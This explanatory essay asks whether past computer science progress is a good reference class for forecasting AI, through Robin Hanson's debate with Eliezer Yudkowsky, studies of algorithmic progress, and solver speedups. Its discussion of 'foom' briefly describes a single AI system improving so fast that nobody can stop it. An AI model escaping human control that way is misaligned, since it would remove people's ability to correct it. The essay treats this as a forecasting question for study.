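# Is past computer science a good reference class for forecasting the pace of AI?

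## What does it mean to use computer science as a reference class for AI?

Using computer science as a reference class for artificial intelligence (AI) means forecasting AI's progress from computing's past progress. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that this is the sensible place to start. His critics reply that AI differs from the rest of computing in ways that make the past record misleading.

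The two positions lead to different readings of AlphaGo Zero, a program the AI company DeepMind published in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI who once shared a blog with Hanson, took the result as strong evidence against him, because the program had improved very quickly by discarding everything people had worked out about Go. Hanson answered in the Overcoming Bias post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) that one large gain should barely change anyone's view of AI progress as a whole, just as one large earthquake should barely change an estimate of how earthquakes in general vary in size. He allowed that two in a row would be stronger evidence. A year later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation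 with Robin Hanson*, he granted that the original AlphaGo stood out from a smooth trend, but thought it no more uneven than the advances computing had produced over 70 years.

When AlphaGo won its first match against a professional, the president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* quotes this remark, then compares the match with the longer history of computer Go. Few people disputed the size of the achievement, but Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which record to judge such a jump against.

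Disagreements of this kind tend to persist even after both sides have argued their case. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 experienced forecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median estimate was 5% among forecasters and 25% among experts. The two groups then exchanged arguments, with rewards for understanding the other side. Afterwards, the forecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' had not changed. The essay's explanation is that people start with beliefs based on a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. The tournament question was about economic growth rather than the pace of AI, but the same explanation applies. Using a reference class lets people state their starting belief in a form that others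 can check.

### The outside view and the inside view

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that a forecaster can use their outcomes to predict the new one. Forecasting this way is called taking the *outside view*, while the *inside view* is a forecast based on the causes at work in the new case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew this distinction in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), where they called the two approaches "external" and "internal".

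A builder who takes the inside view goes through the plan, including the deliveries, the workforce and the weather. No single mishap looks likely, so the builder expects to finish on time. But the building is on time only if nothing goes wrong. If ten independent mishaps could each delay the work, and each has a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. People rarely do this calculation in their heads. A builder who takes the outside view avoids it by looking at how long such buildings usually take.

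Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how he and the consultancy Cowi turned the idea into a procedure for British transport projects. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison, works out how outcomes in that class varied, and places the new project within that spread. For roads, the class held 172 completed projects, and 80% of them overran their budgets by 32% or less. Planners who estimate a new road at £100 million and accept a one-in-five chance of overspending should therefore budget £132 million, and they can reach that figure without a theory of what will go wrong.

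A forecaster who takes the outside view can still use what they know about the case at hand. Kahneman and Tversky recommend a forecast between the class average and the forecaster's own impression. The less accurate such impressions have been in the past, the closer the forecast should be to the average. If similar projects took ten years on average and a manager's hunch is four, the forecast should be ten if such hunches carry no information, four if they are perfectly accurate, and in practice something in between.

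Reference class forecasting has known weaknesses that matter for AI. Flyvbjerg concedes that it may miss outcomes without historical precedent, and that a good class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky call some forecasts essentially unique, such as when medicine will have an effective cure for leukemia. They suggest a partial remedy, which is to forecast a different quantity. The cost of developing a new product may resemble nothing else, but the percentage by which such projects exceed their budgets is comparable across many industries. The same approach helps with AI, because there are many records of how unevenly technical fields improve, even though there are no past arrivals of human-level AI to sample.

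For AI, the forecaster collects past advances in computing, records how large they were and how fast they came, and expects AI's next advances to fall within that range unless there is good evidence otherwise. Hanson calls this the most reasonable default, though others would pick a narrower class or a much wider one.

### Pace, lumpiness and concentration

The claim that AI will advance like computer science could be about *pace*, which is how much a field advances per year on a stated measure. It could also be about *lumpiness*, which is how much of the total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones, or about *concentration*, which is how far ahead of its rivals one team or system can get.

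In a hypothetical market, five companies sell translation software. Every year for ten years, someone finds an improvement that doubles the software's speed, and all five companies have it within a month. After ten years, the software is about a thousand times faster. We can then change one feature of this example at a time.

In one history, the software improves fourfold each year instead of twofold and ends up about a million times faster. The steps are still equal and the companies are still at most a month apart, so only the pace has changed.

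In another scenario, a single discovery in the fourth year makes the software a hundred times faster, and the remaining years bring minor refinements. The discoverer publishes, and everybody catches up within a month, so no company pulls ahead. The decade still ends with a thousandfold gain, so the average pace is unchanged, but progress is much lumpier.

In the last version, the software doubles in speed every year in equal steps, but one company makes every improvement and keeps it secret. After ten years, its rivals are still selling the original program, which puts the company ten years ahead. Anyone who tracked only the best available product would see no difference from the original story.

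Arguments often infer one of these from another. In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson says unusual lumpiness is the main reason he knows of to expect concentration, because a team that finds a big lump might jump far ahead. This also assumes that other teams cannot quickly copy what they see, and the second history shows what happens when they can. Hanson himself expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he expects it to spread across the world rather than stay concentrated. Asya Bergal (2019), who interviewed Hanson, reports that he also thinks big changes should come with a good deal of warning if progress is not lumpy.

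Concentration can be measured by how much time separates the leader from its nearest rival. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI, in its *AI software progress* pages, gave OpenAI's best model 166 points on its capabilities index and Anthropic's best 164. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the top score grows by 14 points a year, so OpenAI's lead was worth about seven weeks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also found that the gap between top models was shrinking. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and a laboratory may have a stronger one in private. They also don't show how lumpy progress is, since two companies can stay level whether they both improve smoothly or both advance in leaps.

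### A measure of lumpiness

Technical improvements usually multiply. A program that becomes twice as fast and then three times as fast again is six times as fast overall. The *log gain* of an advance is the logarithm of its improvement factor. Log gains can be added together, so we can use them to measure each advance's share of the total improvement. In base 10, a twofold improvement has a log gain of about 0.3, a hundredfold improvement 2, and a thousandfold improvement 3. A simple measure of lumpiness is the share of the total log gain that comes from the largest advance or the largest few.

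Two fields could both improve a thousandfold, one in ten equal steps of about 2x and the other in one step of 100x followed by nine of about 1.3x each.

| | Ten equal steps | One large step, nine small |
|---|---|---|
| Largest step | 2x | 100x |
| Log gain of the largest step | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Log gain of the other nine together | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Total log gain | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Share due to the largest step | 10% | 67% |

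Without the logarithms, each advance's share of the raw gain would depend on the order in which the advances came. If speed rises from 1 to 1,000 by repeated doubling, the first doubling adds one unit and the last adds about 500, although both are the same proportional improvement.

The measure depends on what counts as one advance. Joining two doublings into a single fourfold step raises the largest share from 10% to 20%. Longer histories with more steps also tend to look smoother, so comparisons should cover similar spans. The share doesn't include dates either. To account for timing, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. In a field that had been doubling yearly, a hundredfold step equals 6.6 years of progress.

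Progress can also be lumpy in performance without being lumpy in ideas. *Lumpiness*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, points out that a field might need many small insights, most of which make no visible difference until the last one is found and performance jumps. A reader of Overcoming Bias gave the first nuclear bomb as an example: many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Log gain can't describe that jump because the yield started at zero. It suits quantities such as speed or cost, which have a nonzero value before the advance.

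### Compute, algorithmic progress and benchmarks

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. For training a language model, a common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model and D is the number of word fragments in its training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion fragments of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Much of that growth comes from running more chips for longer, so it reflects spending as well as discovery. A forecaster who compares AI with earlier computing has to say whether this growth counts as progress.

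*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that gives the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation. In practice the term also covers better training data. Researchers express this progress as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 2 if a new method halves the compute needed for a given result. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a range from 2x to 50x. Compute itself grows fivefold a year, so his guess implies that AI developers gain the equivalent of 50 times more compute each year, though this figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 10 to 250.

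*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, contributed about 7x out of a total gain of some 20,000x over nine years. Since log(7)/log(20,000) is about 0.2, this one invention accounts for about a fifth of the log gain. The statistical range on the 7x is 3.3x to 45.7x, which puts the share between 12% and 39%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) used a different method and credited two changes with 88% of the log gain it could reconstruct.

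A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that any one benchmark can distinguish models only over a limited range, because all models below that range score 0% and all models above it score 100%. Within the range, scores follow an S-curve as capability rises, so steady progress can look like a sudden jump. If capability rises by the same amount every year, a typical S-curve might give yearly scores of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, with most of the rise in two years. To address this, Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks of differing difficulty into one scale, which became the index that produced the scores of 166 and 164. The evaluation group METR instead reports a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time.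 Time-horizon estimates also become imprecise near the top of their range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for one model, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks at the time had become too easy for it.

METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that work requiring judgment lags behind coding. It gives the example of METR's staff, who asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

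## Why did Robin Hanson expect AI to progress like past computer science?

Hanson worked out his position in a dispute with Yudkowsky that began on their blog in 2008. Yudkowsky feared a scenario now called "foom", in which one small AI system starts improving very fast and soon nobody can stop it. People could influence such a system only before it took off, and since they can't know when that will be, they would have to start work immediately. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that this reasoning is plausible if the scenario is right, but that Yudkowsky and others overestimated how likely the scenario was. Hanania (2023), in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, lists seven of Hanson's main pieces on AI risk, published between 2009 and 2022.

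Foom requires AI progress to be fast, lumpy and extremely concentrated. Hanson mostly argued against the lumpiness because he thought the concentration depended on it.

### Many small steps

Hanson starts with technology in general, where he reads the research on innovation as showing that most of the value comes from many small improvements, with a bigger one now and then. For example, if we plot the speed or energy efficiency of the best railway locomotive available at each date since about 1800, the line is a little uneven, but the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total rise. One reason to expect this pattern, he told AI Impacts, is that a big idea usually needs many smaller insights before it works well. Finding those takes time, so performance can rise gradually even when the idea behind it was big.

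Hanson then argues that computing has behaved the same way. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he described 70 years of fairly steady improvement in hardware and in many algorithms. He said the gain is usually twofold every two years, but sometimes threefold and sometimes 1.5-fold. The log gain of a threefold period is about 2.7 times that of a 1.5-fold period, so progress is uneven, but no single period outweighs all the others.

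Hanson bases his default forecast on this record. He told Hanania that people already try to improve everything they can and spend their money where improvement looks cheapest, and the growth we see is the result of all that effort. So he thinks anyone who predicts a sudden and enormous speed-up has to explain where a much easier way of improving things will come from. Yudkowsky thinks he has explained it. According to a commentator on LessWrong, in *Robin Hanson asks Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, Hanson thinks his opponents merely postulate unusual lumpiness, while Yudkowsky claims to derive it from general principles.

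Hanson's argument is easiest to attack where it moves from the past to the future. A critic can accept the whole record but argue that researchers have found only small improvements because they haven't yet reached the essential parts of intelligence. Hanson replies that this assumes intelligence is simple underneath, whereas he thinks it consists of many separate tools. In his 2018 post, he also admits that there are exceptions, naming nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as cases where a particular big innovation held much of the value. Two exceptions in such a long record don't overturn a default expectation, but many of his critics consider the origin of humans the case most like the arrival of human-level AI.

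### Warning, and the lead of one team

If AI improves in small steps, Hanson expects people to see its problems while they are still small. He compares them to car crashes, which are frequent and local, so engineers could learn from real ones. Someone in the year 1000 who tried to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction would have achieved nothing, because the details that mattered didn't exist yet. He concludes that most work on AI's dangers should wait for concrete systems, though he told AI Impacts that a few people should always be checking whether the time has come. This advice assumes both that AI improves in small steps and that someone can tell how far along it is. In 2019, Hanson thought experienced researchers could tell, and that they agreed it was not close.

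Small steps should also keep any one AI team from getting far ahead of the others. In the interview with Hanania, Hanson makes a comparison with large corporations, which can do far more than any one person and constantly work to improve themselves. None has taken over the world, because other firms are improving too.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, Hanson (2023) adds two conditions to lumpiness. He writes that very lumpy advances are rare, and so are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. One reader objected that lumpiness and breadth are probably correlated, because a system able to improve itself would have both. If so, we can't multiply their small probabilities as though they were independent.

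A system could also become dominant without a lumpy innovation, because doing many tasks together is cheaper than splitting them among separate systems. Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) treats this as a separate kind of lumpiness, in tasks instead of innovations. Hanson compares it to the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant companies, but most scholars today don't, because a firm gains from doing its own work mainly where the work needs close coordination. So his case against concentration depends on the economics of firms as well as the record of innovation.

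### The 2012 estimate of pace

None of this gives a date. Hanson's view of the pace came from asking researchers about their own fields.

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences true, and 7.9% both true and about something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson called this good work on a very hard problem. He guessed that his own area of AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability over the previous 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference with 20 years' experience roughly agreed.

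If a field covers 10% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years at that pace, so 180 remain. At 5%, it takes 400 years, so 380 remain. Hanson gave a looser estimate of at least a century, and maybe a great many centuries, at current rates.

He kept asking until 2017. To avoid a biased sample, he asked about each field as researchers had defined it 20 years earlier, since a field defined in hindsight might count as a field only because it had succeeded. These are some of the answers, with the remaining time they imply if the pace stays constant.

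| Researcher and year | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change in pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
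| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

The specialists disagreed even about similar work. Rossi thought constraint reasoning had come a tenth of the way to human-level ability, but Kautz and another specialist, Boi Faltings, told Hanson that programs for solving constraint problems had already matched or passed people 20 years before. They must have meant different things by human-level ability in that field.

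The reports of acceleration matter more for the forecast. When AI Impacts summarized the survey in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one respondent had noticed any. Three more reported it in 2015 and 2016, all dating it to the previous few years. Even a modest acceleration would shorten the forecast a great deal. A field that covered 10% of the distance in 20 years would need another 180 years at the same pace, but under 40 if its pace doubled every decade.

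### Why he distrusted direct questions about dates

When surveys asked AI researchers directly for a date, they typically answered about 50 years, as Bergal notes. Hanson thought such answers deserved less trust, because they changed with the wording. Researchers gave much later dates for when most people would lose their jobs than for when computers could do nearly everything, later by something like a factor of two. In his view the dates should be close together, since employers will use computers for whatever computers do more cheaply. (The gap is less damaging if researchers were allowing time for companies and laws to adapt.)

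Hanson explained the inconsistency with construal-level theory, a psychological theory that says people rely on simple theories and feel confident when asked about something distant and abstract, but notice the difficulties when asked about something close to them. For example, someone who expects a happy marriage may be much less sure about getting through next week with a particular partner. Similarly, Hanson told AI Impacts, a researcher who has spent 20 years on one set of problems remembers all the remaining obstacles, and so gives a better basis for a forecast.

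But to answer his question with a percentage, a researcher has to judge both how far the field has come and how far it still has to go. The advantage Hanson describes applies to the first judgment, but the second concerns something distant and abstract, which is the kind of judgment he distrusts. The result also varies greatly with the group surveyed. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied his method to two surveys, assuming that progress continues at a constant pace and that human-level AI (HLAI) arrives when the median subfield reaches it. The result was 372 years for Hanson's informal survey and 36 years for AI Impacts' own larger survey from 2016.

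### How lumpiness changes the forecast

Hanson's estimates of pace and lumpiness both affect how likely he thinks human-level AI is to arrive early. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If everything depends on one discovery that could come at any time, he told AI Impacts, the chance is about one in 200 every year, including next year. He considered that chance high enough to justify preparing now. If progress instead comes in many small pieces, human-level AI will arrive close to the average, perhaps 10% earlier or later, which rules out next year.

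A simple model makes this precise. Let human-level AI need N equal steps that arrive at random, one after another, at a constant average rate, and let T be the average time for all of them. In t years we expect m = Nt/T steps. Because the steps are random, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of events that occur independently at a steady rate. The chance of getting all N steps within t years is

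P = 1 − e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)!)

If the average wait is 200 years and the period is 20 years, then with one step, m is 0.1 and P is 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or 9.5%. With ten steps, m is 1, so we expect one step in the next 20 years but need ten.

| Steps needed | Chance within 20 years if the average wait is 200 years | Chance within 20 years if the average wait is 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
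| 3 | 0.4% | 58% |
| 10 | One in ten million | 54% |

The number of steps, N, makes an enormous difference when the average wait, T, is 200 years, but hardly matters when T is 20 years. Smooth progress makes the arrival of human-level AI predictable without making it late. In this model the standard deviation of the arrival time is T/√N, so Hanson's figure of 10% either way corresponds to about 100 steps.

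The model also shows why Hanson cared about how much of the work is done. If five of the ten steps are done and the other five take an average of 20 years each, the chance of finishing in the next five years is about seven in a million. A forecaster who ignored the steps and assumed the same chance every year, with an average wait of 200 years, would put it at 2.5%.

These tiny probabilities hold only if we are sure of the average wait. Suppose a forecaster accepts the ten steps and gives a 90% chance that the average wait is 200 years and a 10% chance that it is 20. The chance of arrival within 20 years is then about 0.1 × 54%, or 5.4%, almost all of it from the possibility of the shorter wait. That is roughly half a million times the chance for someone certain of the longer one. The more smoothly Hanson expects AI to advance, the more his confidence that it is far away depends on his estimate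 of the pace, which came from a small survey with inconsistent answers.

The amount of warning also depends on pace. If ten steps take 200 years on average, the ninth comes about 20 years before the last. If they take 20 years, it comes about two years before, which may be too late to build up a field of research and agree on rules. The model also assumes that steps keep arriving at the same rate. Hanson accepted that limit on his own forecast, saying that past experience stops being relevant if the kinds of problems, tools, people or incentives change.

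### What would change his mind

Yudkowsky complained on Sam Harris's podcast that he couldn't see what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson replied in his 2018 post that two big lumps of progress in a row would change his mind, as would unusually uneven citations in machine learning.

The citation test assumes that bigger advances attract more citations. Hanson had read that if you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the results follow nearly the same curve in most fields. If machine learning had recently become much lumpier than other research, a few of its papers should have an unusually large share of the citations. He predicted that they wouldn't. He soon added that citations might depend on how a paper ranks within its field instead of how big an advance it made. Citations would then follow the same curve everywhere,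 even if some fields were lumpier. Hanson thought this unlikely, but if it is true, an ordinary curve for machine learning would be very weak evidence that the field isn't unusually lumpy. He suggested the value of patents as a more direct measure.

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that the most obvious evidence would be a single innovation that greatly improved a system's performance. As a researcher, he had noticed that papers often credited a system's success to its architecture, the way its parts fit together, but he suspected that most good systems were good because people had put a lot of work into them. He proposed testing this by having people build systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, then comparing the results. An architecture that improves a system by 10% is useful but changes little, while one that makes it 100 times better could suddenly put whoever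 finds it far ahead of everyone else, so the test bears on concentration as well as lumpiness.

Human evolution could supply similar evidence. Hanson reads the research as showing that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture. In his account, humans became somewhat better at watching others, copying them, controlling fine movements and making distinct sounds, and these abilities together let people build up knowledge over generations. He would reconsider if scientists found a major architectural difference, such as a structure that lets humans do more with abstract ideas. But even on his account, several modest changes had an enormous effect once they crossed a threshold. Small advances in intelligence could therefore have a sudden, large effect on the world, and his test of brain architecture wouldn't detect that.

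He also proposed tracking job automation. O*NET, a database of American occupations, has 20 years of ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of job are, on a scale from one to five. If jobs began to automate faster, or if different features began to predict which jobs automate, he would take that as a sign that the trend had changed. Most automation has nothing to do with AI, so he wanted someone to separate out the part that does. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he suggested a sign that might come earlier. If investors expected AI to transform the economy, the prices of suitable computers and of the companies likely to own the software should rise, along with the wages of people who could build it.

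Most of these tests are designed to detect lumps. If AI still advanced in small steps but ten times as often, Hanson might find no big lumps in a row, ordinary citations and no decisive architecture, even as human-level AI arrived ten times sooner. Only the data on jobs and investment could reveal such a change, and job ratings would reveal it only after employers had started using the systems.

### Whether he has changed his view

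Hanson's statements changed little up to mid-2024. *Robin Hanson asks Why Not Wait On AI Risk* quotes him writing in June 2022 that current machine learning systems were similar in ability and improving gradually. On the Future of Life Institute podcast that November, he repeated the method of his 2012 estimate with a different milestone, when computers and software earn as much income as human workers. He said that if machines still had five times as far to go as they had come in 20 years, reaching that point would take a century, and that his own earlier estimates had been several centuries.

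He made this projection for the case where nothing else happens first. Civilization might collapse, the trend might break, or people might learn to run detailed simulations of human brains on computers, which he thought could make the economy double every month instead of every 15 years. His forecast that ordinary AI will take a long time is therefore compatible with very rapid change from brain simulations.

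In 2023, according to Hanania, Hanson put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at under 1%. His forecast that year for when AI would surpass people at almost all tasks was "Centuries", according to *2023 in AI predictions*.

Hanson's July 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, may suggest a shorter forecast. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira writes that Hanson thinks human-level AI could take a hundred years, but that is Shapira's wording. Hanson himself said it was "not at all crazy" to think people would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100, which is compatible with a forecast of either one century or several.

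In the debate, Hanson said the most relevant measure to watch was the share of jobs that AI can do more cheaply than people. Shapira preferred to track how many kinds of problem AI can handle and how well, and pointed to self-driving cars in San Francisco, which had become very capable before they replaced many drivers. Hanson answered that before tracking anything besides jobs, he would need a theory of what else was going to happen and a reason to believe it.

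## How have algorithms in computer science improved over the decades?

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, such as putting a list of names in order. Hanson's default forecast relies on a record of fairly steady improvement in many algorithms as well as in hardware. Researchers have checked that record by calculating how many steps each algorithm needs and by timing old and new programs on the same problems. Progress looks much more uneven in the step counts than in the timings.

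### One discovery, two sizes

Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. It needs about n² steps for a list of n items. Merge sort repeatedly splits the list in half and then merges the pieces in order, which takes about n log n steps. The logarithm is in base 2 because it counts how many times we can halve the list.

| Items in the list | n² steps | n log n steps | Improvement | Log gain |
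|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100x | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000x | 4.7 |

On a machine that does a million steps a second, merge sort cuts the time to sort a thousand items from one second to a hundredth of a second, a saving few people would notice. For a million items, it cuts the time from nearly 12 days to 20 seconds. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, the gain equals about 13 years of hardware progress for a thousand items and about 31 years for a million. The size of the improvement from this one discovery therefore depends on the length of the list.

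### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, applied this kind of calculation across computer science. They listed the problems treated as important in 57 textbooks, published since the 1960s and drawn from 11 areas of the subject. They grouped the algorithms that solve each problem into a family, 113 in all, and searched more than 1,100 research papers for improvements. A new algorithm counted only if it guaranteed an exact answer and its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with problem size than before. By this standard, families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm.

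To get a yearly rate, they divided the old number of steps by the new number and spread the result over the t years in question:

yearly improvement = (old steps / new steps)^(1/t) − 1

This formula turns sudden jumps into a smooth average rate. For example, the maximum subarray problem asks for the run of neighboring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took n³ steps, and soon found one that took n². Shamos then reached n log n, and in 1982 Kadane reached n. The order of growth has not improved since. For a list of a million numbers, these three advances cut the number of steps by factors of a million, 50,000 and 20, or a trillion altogether. Averaged over 40 years, a trillionfold gain is a doubling every year, but all of it came in the first five years, and Grenander's n² method accounts for half of it on a log scale.

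Sherry and Thompson compared each family's yearly rate with the growth in the speed of computer chips from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size (n) | Median family's yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improves more than hardware only when n is about a trillion. But few families are close to the median. Just under half showed little or no improvement even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In the fast group, the first algorithm for each problem needed an exponential number of steps, such as 2ⁿ, and later ones needed only a power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, far too many steps for any computer, while n³ is only a million.

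Methods with better growth rarely seem to need so many extra steps that the gain is lost in practice. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the fuller step counts for 65% of their algorithm families and found almost the same gains as before. One exception is the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, whose constant multipliers are so large that, as of 2021, nobody had built a practical program from it.

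A more serious limitation is that they counted only changes in the order of growth. They describe algorithmic improvements as "large, but infrequent", in contrast to the smooth progress of hardware. Their method would give that result even if small improvements were common, because it ignores changes that only make a program twice as fast. It also leaves out approximate methods, which many real programs use.

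In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known and started 23 new ones. Both rates fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest this was because some algorithms had already reached the mathematical optimum, or because the easy discoveries had run out.

### Grace's six domains

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) relied mostly on measured performance. Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, to learn how fast AI might improve once intelligence itself was software. She concluded that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware to progress on the tasks she studied, and that the gains were mostly incremental and fairly smooth over periods of years. This is close to what Hanson would expect.

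Satisfiability (SAT) solvers, the first of her domains, search for a way to make a set of logical conditions all true. She measured chess programs in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player 100 points ahead should score about 64%, and Go programs in stones, the game's unit of handicap.

| Domain | Size of the gains | How jumpy | Compared with hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | Solving time fell 19% a year, 2007–2011 | 13% a year at first, then 36% | Similar machines throughout |
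| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | Smooth until a large jump in 2008 | Hardware gave roughly half |
| Go | About one stone a year for three decades | Four stones in one year, none in three others | Hardware gave roughly half |
| Factoring | Record grew 5.5 digits a year | Fairly even over a few years | Unclear, since computing time also rose 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | Unclear | Hardware gave roughly half |
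| Integer programming | Speed doubled every year | Some versions gained over five times as much as others | Tests mostly on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Some vision tasks had recently sped up | Not separated |

The SAT figure is based on 189 comparisons on problems that appeared in two consecutive solver competitions. (Grace's summary gives a lower range for SAT as a whole, 5–15% a year.) On average, a problem took 35% less time after two years, but results varied widely. Some problems took almost no time, some took exactly as long as before, and a few took up to ten times longer. Solvers improved by 24% a year on problems that had originally taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9% a year on those that had taken less than one second.

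Grace warns that some of her examples probably overstate progress. The physics figures come from a report that argued for more spending on simulations, and integer programming came to people's attention because it had improved so much. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated her estimate of 50–100% "with low confidence". A later study, *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), attributes between 49% and 94% of the gains in fields such as chess, Go and weather prediction to computing power, which leaves between 6% and 51% for algorithms and other causes.

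Algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates, which is odd because different people work on them. Hanson suggests in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore until computers get faster. If he is right, the past pace of algorithms depended on hardware growth, so forecasters can't assume the same pace when hardware grows at a different rate.

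### Solvers on identical machines

Running old and new programs on the same computer is the clearest way to separate software improvements from hardware improvements. The best records of such tests are for linear and integer programming. A linear program finds the best plan when costs and limits are proportional to the amounts involved, such as how much of each fuel a refinery should make. Integer programs are usually harder because some of the amounts have to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send.

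Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that between 1988 and 2004 algorithms made linear programming about 3,300 times faster, while machines became 1,600 times faster. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, illustrates where such gains came from with a planning problem that the 1988 version of CPLEX, a commercial solver, took 29.8 days to solve. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59 seconds, which is 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. All three used the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. Sherry and Thompson's method would miss this improvement because it came from better ways of carrying out an old algorithm.

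For integer programming, Bixby ran 12 versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 real problems. The solver became about 29,000 times faster over that period. The largest speedup, in 1998, was slightly more than tenfold, or about 22% of the total gain on a log scale. The next largest was nearly 5.5-fold, or another 17%. Progress was therefore moderately lumpy, with two of the 11 steps accounting for almost two-fifths of it. The largest step's share is close to the transformer's share of progress in language models, as estimated by Ho and colleagues.

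The 1998 step came from combining existing ideas. Bixby explains that researchers had been publishing relevant theory for about 30 years, but almost none of it had reached commercial solvers, whose basic methods dated from the 1970s. The CPLEX team then set out to include as many of these ideas as possible in a single version. Anyone who followed the research could have known about the ideas, but Bixby thinks even the leading researchers would have said beforehand that such a result was impossible. Similarly, in the mid-1980s many people thought linear programming software had gone about as far as it could go, just before its fastest period of progress. This weakens Hanson's case for relying on experienced researchers' estimates of how far their field still has to go, because they may remember the obstacles well and still underestimate what existing ideas can do in combination.

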